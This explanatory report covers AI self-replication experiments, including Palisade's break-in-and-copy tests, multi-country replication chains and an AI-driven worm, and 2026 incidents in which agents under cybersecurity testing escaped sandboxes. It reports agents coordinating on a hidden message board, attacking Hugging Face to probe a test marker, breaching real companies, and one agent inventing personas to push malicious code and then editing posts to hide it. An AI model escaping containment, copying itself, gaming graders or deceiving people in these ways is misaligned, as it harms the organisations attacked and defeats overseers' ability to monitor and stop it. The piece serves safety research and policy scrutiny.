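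Four of the models were open-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and these copied their own weights. The six Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. They installed the largest of the Qwen models instead, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* also explains. Their scores therefore measure how well they can break in and install a model, which is only part of copying themselves. After Claude Opus 4.6 installs Qwen on a machine, Qwen has to make the next attempt, and it would be much more likely to fail than Claude.

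### Breaking in and finishing the copy

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column gives the share of successful break-ins that led to a working copy.

| Model | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy | Copies per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 64% | 19% | 30% |
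| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 58% | 33% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 81% | 83% |

GPT-5 never produced a working copy in 47 runs, nor did GPT-5.1 in 85, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of its runs. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of its 47 runs, so it usually failed after breaking in.

The Claude models improved only at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the target every time but usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of the copies answered requests. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 rarely failed at any step.

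The largest Qwen model had a different problem. The team had split its work between two agents, one to break in and one to copy, so that neither would run out of room for text. In half of the 30 runs where the first agent took control, the second never started. The paper attributes most later failures to time limits and lack of room for text rather than to limits of capability. That seems too generous, because an agent outside the laboratory would also run out of room. But better software could fix such problems without any change to the model, so the Qwen rates probably understate what a determined person could achieve.

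GPT-5.4's 33% success rate comes from only 36 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 20% to 50%. Qwen3.6 also scored 33%, but it was copying its own smaller file and used different supporting software, so the equal scores do not show that the two models are equally good at the task.

The success rates also depend on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time and the largest Qwen model 62%. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 15% and 7%, while Opus 4.6 still succeeds 72% of the time. Leaving refusals out makes sense for an open-weight model, because retraining can remove them. For a closed model, the lower figures better reflect what an ordinary user could do, although refusals in the experiment were inconsistent.

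### The chain

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the most striking run, the team started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model once, on a rented machine in Canada. Without human intervention, the model broke into a machine in the United States and installed itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. The last copy was still working when the team ended the experiment.

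This shows that a chain is possible but gives little idea of how often one would succeed. If each hop independently had a 33% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about once in 28 attempts. Palisade measured frequency better with the largest Qwen model in a controlled setting, where the team saved each successful copy and used it to start many new attempts. Excluding refusals, the success rates were 19% on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. At those rates, three successful hops in a row would happen about once in 900 attempts.

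A real outbreak would grow if each copy made more than one further copy, on average, before somebody shut it down. Each copy could try many machines, so the outbreak could grow even if some attempts failed. At a 33% success rate, a copy would need to try just over three suitable machines, and at 6%, about 16. The supply of suitable machines may therefore matter more than the success rate.

### What Palisade supplied

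The researchers gave the agents a good deal of help:

- an instruction to break in and replicate,
- the name and address of the target, so the agent did not have to search for one,
- suitable processors and enough storage on every target,
- one easy flaw in each target, with login details stored where real websites rarely keep them,
- no defenders and no defensive software.

The researchers acknowledge these limits. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that have the right processors, can be reached from the internet and are weak enough to break into. Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have such processors. The largest Qwen model needs two data-centre chips and about 119 gigabytes of storage, but the two Qwen3.6 models need only one chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

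An agent that breaks into a machine gets hardware without needing an income, because the owner pays that rent. The theft also gives the owner a reason to notice. The paper argues that copies could spread faster than companies respond, since each takes 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers intrusions of all kinds, many of which leave few visible signs. Moving a hundred gigabytes and then occupying an expensive processor is harder to miss, at least outside AI companies, where both are routine.

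The team told the agents to replicate, so the experiment measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about a model spreading on its own. Such criminals could also tell an agent to replicate, and could give it a list of targets.

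### Experiments before and after

Earlier studies did not require models to break into another machine. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems on a machine the systems could already use, and 11 made a running copy of themselves at least once in ten tries. One forum poster called the capability shown in the same group's previous study, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, rather trivial, since the agent mostly copied and ran files. That describes the task fairly, but GPT-5's failures a year later suggest that even the copying can be hard.

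In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when nobody tells them to replicate. They had 21 models run an online service on a cluster of computers, and more than half showed a strong tendency to make more copies than the job needed. But adding copies was the normal way to handle heavy demand, and the agents already had the machines and permission to use them, so the result is better evidence of wasteful management than of an urge to spread. The models also differed greatly, with one Qwen model making too many copies in every trial and Claude Sonnet 4 in none.

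The same Shanghai laboratory used this test on 20 models in the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Models of middling ability with weak safety constraints did worst. The February 2026 edition added a scenario in which the agent faced persistent threats of termination. These studies share several researchers and much of their method, so they amount to one line of evidence.

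A month after Palisade's paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a more varied test. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but the worm in this test used a small open-weight model to work out a new attack for each target. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common weaknesses, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run.

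The worm installed the model on infected machines with suitable processors, and copies on weaker devices sent their requests to those machines, so most infected machines did not need to run the model. This avoids Palisade's requirement that every target have the right processor. But it also makes the weaker copies dependent on a few powerful machines, which are obvious first targets for defenders. Guan and colleagues point out that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. They also deliberately left out features that would have made it harder to detect.

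### Harder targets

Palisade's targets were so easy that the break-in rates are weak evidence of how models would perform against defended networks. Opus 4.6 almost always took control in Palisade's test, but in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

Models' hacking ability has since improved very quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had much stronger security than the April one, and nobody had planted a way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and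 cost $168.

The test still left out some of what protects a real company. Zorz reports that the models ran with their safeguards off and that the network had automatic protection but no person or AI responding to alarms. The testers had turned off some standard Windows defences, and a set-up mistake let the models reach protected systems sooner than intended. The earlier of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, has also failed against some real software and hardware. Irregular's evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that it solved 39% of the hard challenges but none in the top category.

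With those caveats, the best models are no longer limited to finding and using easy flaws. This removes one of the main reasons for discounting Palisade's result, but only for closed models, which would have to steal their weights from their developer before they could copy themselves. Open-weight models can copy themselves freely, but they are worse at hacking. AISI's 2025 tests found them 6 to 10 months behind closed models, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. If it stays that small, an open-weight model could match the Astra models some time in 2027. AISI cautioned, though, that its finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden jumps that closed models made last spring.

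Better hacking skills also don't supply the hardware needed to run a model. The December test ended when the model had administrator access, and it did not have to install anything large. An ordinary office network has plenty of computers but perhaps none that can run a frontier model.

### Skill that moves with the file

In the historical cases, the people doing the copying usually had to rebuild the skill, as the Soviet anthrax workers at Stepnogorsk did over several years. In Palisade's chain, the copy in India started with all the general skill of the copy in Canada because it had the same weights.

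An experiment by the artificial-life researcher Arend Hintze shows how much this depends on copying the file. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), Hintze had a very small Qwen model teach a new one. The pupil trained on text its teacher had generated, and learned to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, not only the word that appeared. This is the closest thing a model has to an apprenticeship. After about two days on a rented data-centre chip, the pupil's advantage over random guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its teacher's. Hintze's best estimate was that this share would level off at about 41% with further teaching, though the data also fitted a steady rise. By contrast, Palisade's agent copied the weights of a model 45 times as large in less than an hour, with no loss.

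A copied model is therefore in almost the opposite position to Libya, which could buy centrifuges but lacked people who could run them. Copying the model's file also copies its skill, but doesn't supply hardware or an income.

Still, an agent's skill also depends on the software around the model, which controls what the model can see and remember and which actions it can take. Guan and colleagues think their small model could reason well enough to attack a network but lacked technical knowledge, so they built software that supplied the missing facts when needed. The worm exploited three flaws made public after the model's training had ended, by reading published notices about them. Much of the worm's ability therefore came from the software and the notices, and a copy without them would have been far less capable. But the software consists of small files and the notices are public pages,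 so both are much easier to move than the weights.

Local conditions are harder to transfer. In Palisade's controlled chain, all nine copies that received the weights on the first machine ended up working, compared with 10 of 22 on the second and 6 of 16 on the third. The model was identical throughout, and the later copies were still very good at taking control of their targets. One possible reason for the decline is that each copy had to make sense of how an earlier agent had set up its machine before it could reproduce that setup. The targets also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this. The process looks a little like the adaptation at Stepnogorsk, though the agents had about an hour for it rather than three years.

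Hintze considers a broader objection, that a language model does not really replicate itself because it relies on machines and code it did not make. He replies that no organism meets that standard either; a virus, for example, depends on its host for almost everything. His reply works as a point about definitions, but in practice, dependence on a host gives people a way to intervene. Hintze expects that large models would be easy to catch spreading because they need so much computing power.

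Exact copying also preserves a model's faults. The smaller Qwen3.5 model took control of its target nine times but never found the files it was supposed to copy. A thousand copies of it would probably have had the same trouble, whereas human copiers, though slower to train, did not all make the same mistakes. Runs of one model do vary, because it chooses its words partly at random, and an agent can learn from its failures and leave notes for the next copy. But a defence that reliably stops one copy is likely to stop most others until somebody changes the model or its software.

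## The 2026 escapes from test environments

Palisade told its agents to break into machines it had set up for the purpose. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under test had attacked real organisations, though nobody had told them to. The agents were all working on cybersecurity exercises, which typically required them to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, the testers had usually switched off safeguards that released versions have.

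### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The largest incident grew out of a problem that OpenAI staff had already partly noticed. The company's agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during training in May, some of them began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service and then reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI repaired it, which incidentally wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

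By the next day the agents had a new message board and internet access again. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what followed. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents that used the board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

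The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they expected an automated marker to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the marker worked, whereas The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its goal as stealing solutions. OpenAI's version of the marker didn't make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

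Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received the decisive alert on 19 July, when agents were taking over part of its research systems, and connected the two events the next day. By then its agents had had internet access for 11 or 12 days, and The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

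OpenAI stopped the test, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and locked away the weights of the main model involved, an internal research model. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI took nine days to find every version, even though it was searching its own servers and had strong reason to hurry.

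The independent investigators acknowledge limits to their work. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, and nearly all the data they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

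OpenAI disclosed a smaller escape the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, and OpenAI had paused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. The search covered 141,006 test runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts later confirmed those three and found a fourth that the first had missed. In every case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error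 had left the model connected.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise |
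| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security firm's credentials | Argued itself back to the view that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

The Opus 4.6 case happened in January and went undiscovered for about seven months, while the earliest of the others happened in April and went undiscovered for about three. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. The software repository's own security system removed the package after it had been public for about an hour.

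Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model was looking for a flag when it broke into another organisation's systems. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a configuration error by Irregular, Meta's outside testing firm. Irregular had also built the environments in Anthropic's cases. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* quotes a source who said that the model changed the hacked company's internal systems. Public accounts do not establish how long the intrusion went unnoticed or what ended it.

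Google had found three cases of its own by July but disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. According to Willison (2026), Google said that its model had entered protected systems by guessing passwords or using publicly exposed credentials, and had withdrawn each time it found that the company was real. Google thought the cases did not warrant disclosure because they had done no harm. That is a poor reason, since other developers could have checked their own tests sooner if Google had disclosed the cases earlier.

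### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its case was not an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated company networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%).

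Most of the actions were part of one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

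These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's much lower rate of six runs with an intrusion out of the first 141,006. All of the institute's agents had internet access, but Anthropic's statement doesn't give the number of its runs that were actually connected.

### Breaking out and surviving alone

A runaway model needs its weights, hardware to run them on, and money or a sponsor. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its first three incidents, and its later assessment of all four found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. The institute reports that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's internal systems. OpenAI describes no copying of weights in its blog post, but it doesn't expressly rule it out or explain whether the access agents gained on 19 July could have led them to the weights. Public reports of the Meta and Google cases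 mention no copying.

None of these accounts describes an agent that obtained hardware to run its own model, or that kept working after its developer shut it down. OpenAI's agents controlled other people's machines for several days and used them to run commands, relay traffic and store files, but the model itself kept running on OpenAI's computers. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face subsided on 12 July, partly because it had produced nothing useful and partly because many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified. Analysing the transcripts alone used about $400,000 worth of AI credits in six days, which gives some idea of how much free computing the agents had been getting.

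The incidents are therefore strong evidence that agents can break out, but weak evidence about whether they could survive alone. One incident did test, on a small scale, what happens when an agent lacks money. Mythos 5 tried to get a phone number so that it could register an email address. It tried payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency, but could not find the money to buy one. It then found a free email service that didn't require a number, so the lack of money did not stop the attack. An agent is unlikely to find a free substitute for the 64 data-centre chips that the largest models may need. However, Mythos 5 was trying to pass a test, so its failure to buy a number reveals little about how much it could earn if that were its goal.

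In the institute's study, agents could open accounts with false identities but could not win over a wary maintainer. RepliBench's models had failed formal identity checks in 2025. The 2026 agents mostly avoided such checks by opening free accounts or using credentials that people had carelessly exposed.

Agents left behind access that later agents could use. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to become administrators again. Later agents in the institute's study also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had set up. An agent's work can continue after the agent is gone, as long as somebody keeps starting new agents that can find what it left. In these cases the testers did so unintentionally. A runaway agent would need a sponsor or an income to keep new agents starting.

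The OpenAI case also bears on collective knowledge, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the hardest part of a weapons programme to reproduce. Within hours of finding one another, agents with no managers divided up work, assigned tasks and agreed on signals for "stop" and "wait". Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have. It helped that hundreds of the agents were copies of one model, that OpenAI had trained that model to collaborate, and that everything they needed to share could be written down. They still got in each other's way, and they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist because, like Libya's nuclear engineers, they had nobody who could tell them they were mistaken.

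The agents also did not need to be stealthy. They crashed a company-wide service, and they mostly tried to hide their actions from the automated marker, not from people. They lasted as long as they did because the staff who saw the early signs did not recognise how serious those signs were. The events of July closely fit METR's judgement that spring that such agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them robust.

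### Faulty tests and ordinary weaknesses

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. Someone had connected the wrong machines to the internet, and the models had been told they were in a simulation and acted as if they were. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) draws the same contrast between the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta and the OpenAI case, where an agent escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Irregular was involved at both Anthropic and Meta, so those incidents are less independent than a list of companies suggests.

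In September Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for two newer models.

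Impossible tasks seem to have made the problem worse. Most of these OpenAI tasks had never been solved, and in some of the institute's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. But some of the institute's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to succeed. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about open-weight models, because whoever runs one decides which protections to keep.

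The set-up errors explain how agents reached the internet at Anthropic and Meta, but not how agents got into other companies' systems. Anthropic's models mostly relied on weak passwords and services that required no login, and Google's on guessed or exposed credentials. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* makes the point that testers had not planted these weaknesses, and the evidence supports it, although IBM has a commercial interest in making it. An agent spreading from machine to machine would meet the same weaknesses even if no tester had made a mistake.

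Some ordinary defences worked. Hugging Face detected its intruders before OpenAI knew about them, the software repository removed the malicious package within about an hour, and a volunteer maintainer rejected the bad code. But the institute thought that in several cases the defences had only narrowly succeeded, and had depended on people being alert.

### Risk ratings and inquiries

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its estimate for high-stakes situations to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rating covers many kinds of misaligned behaviour, so it is not an estimate of the chance that a model would escape and keep itself running.

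OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and accepted that current models make a loss of control possible. It paused some training, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold in late August. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they train or take tests with tools. Its July monitors did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its late-August system would have raised the alarm more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face, but by then the company knew what to look for. Another reason for caution about monitoring is that one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because, after reading the model's reasoning, it too concluded that the environment was simulated.

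In a letter, US Senator Blunt Rochester pressed Meta about its containment, monitoring and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards. US Representative Casar's office objected in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection is fair, since Anthropic started looking for incidents two days after OpenAI's announcement and its first search still missed a case.

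METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks, and the UK institute also plans to have METR review its case. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods, which investigators could use to find out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The OpenAI investigation did not cover that question.
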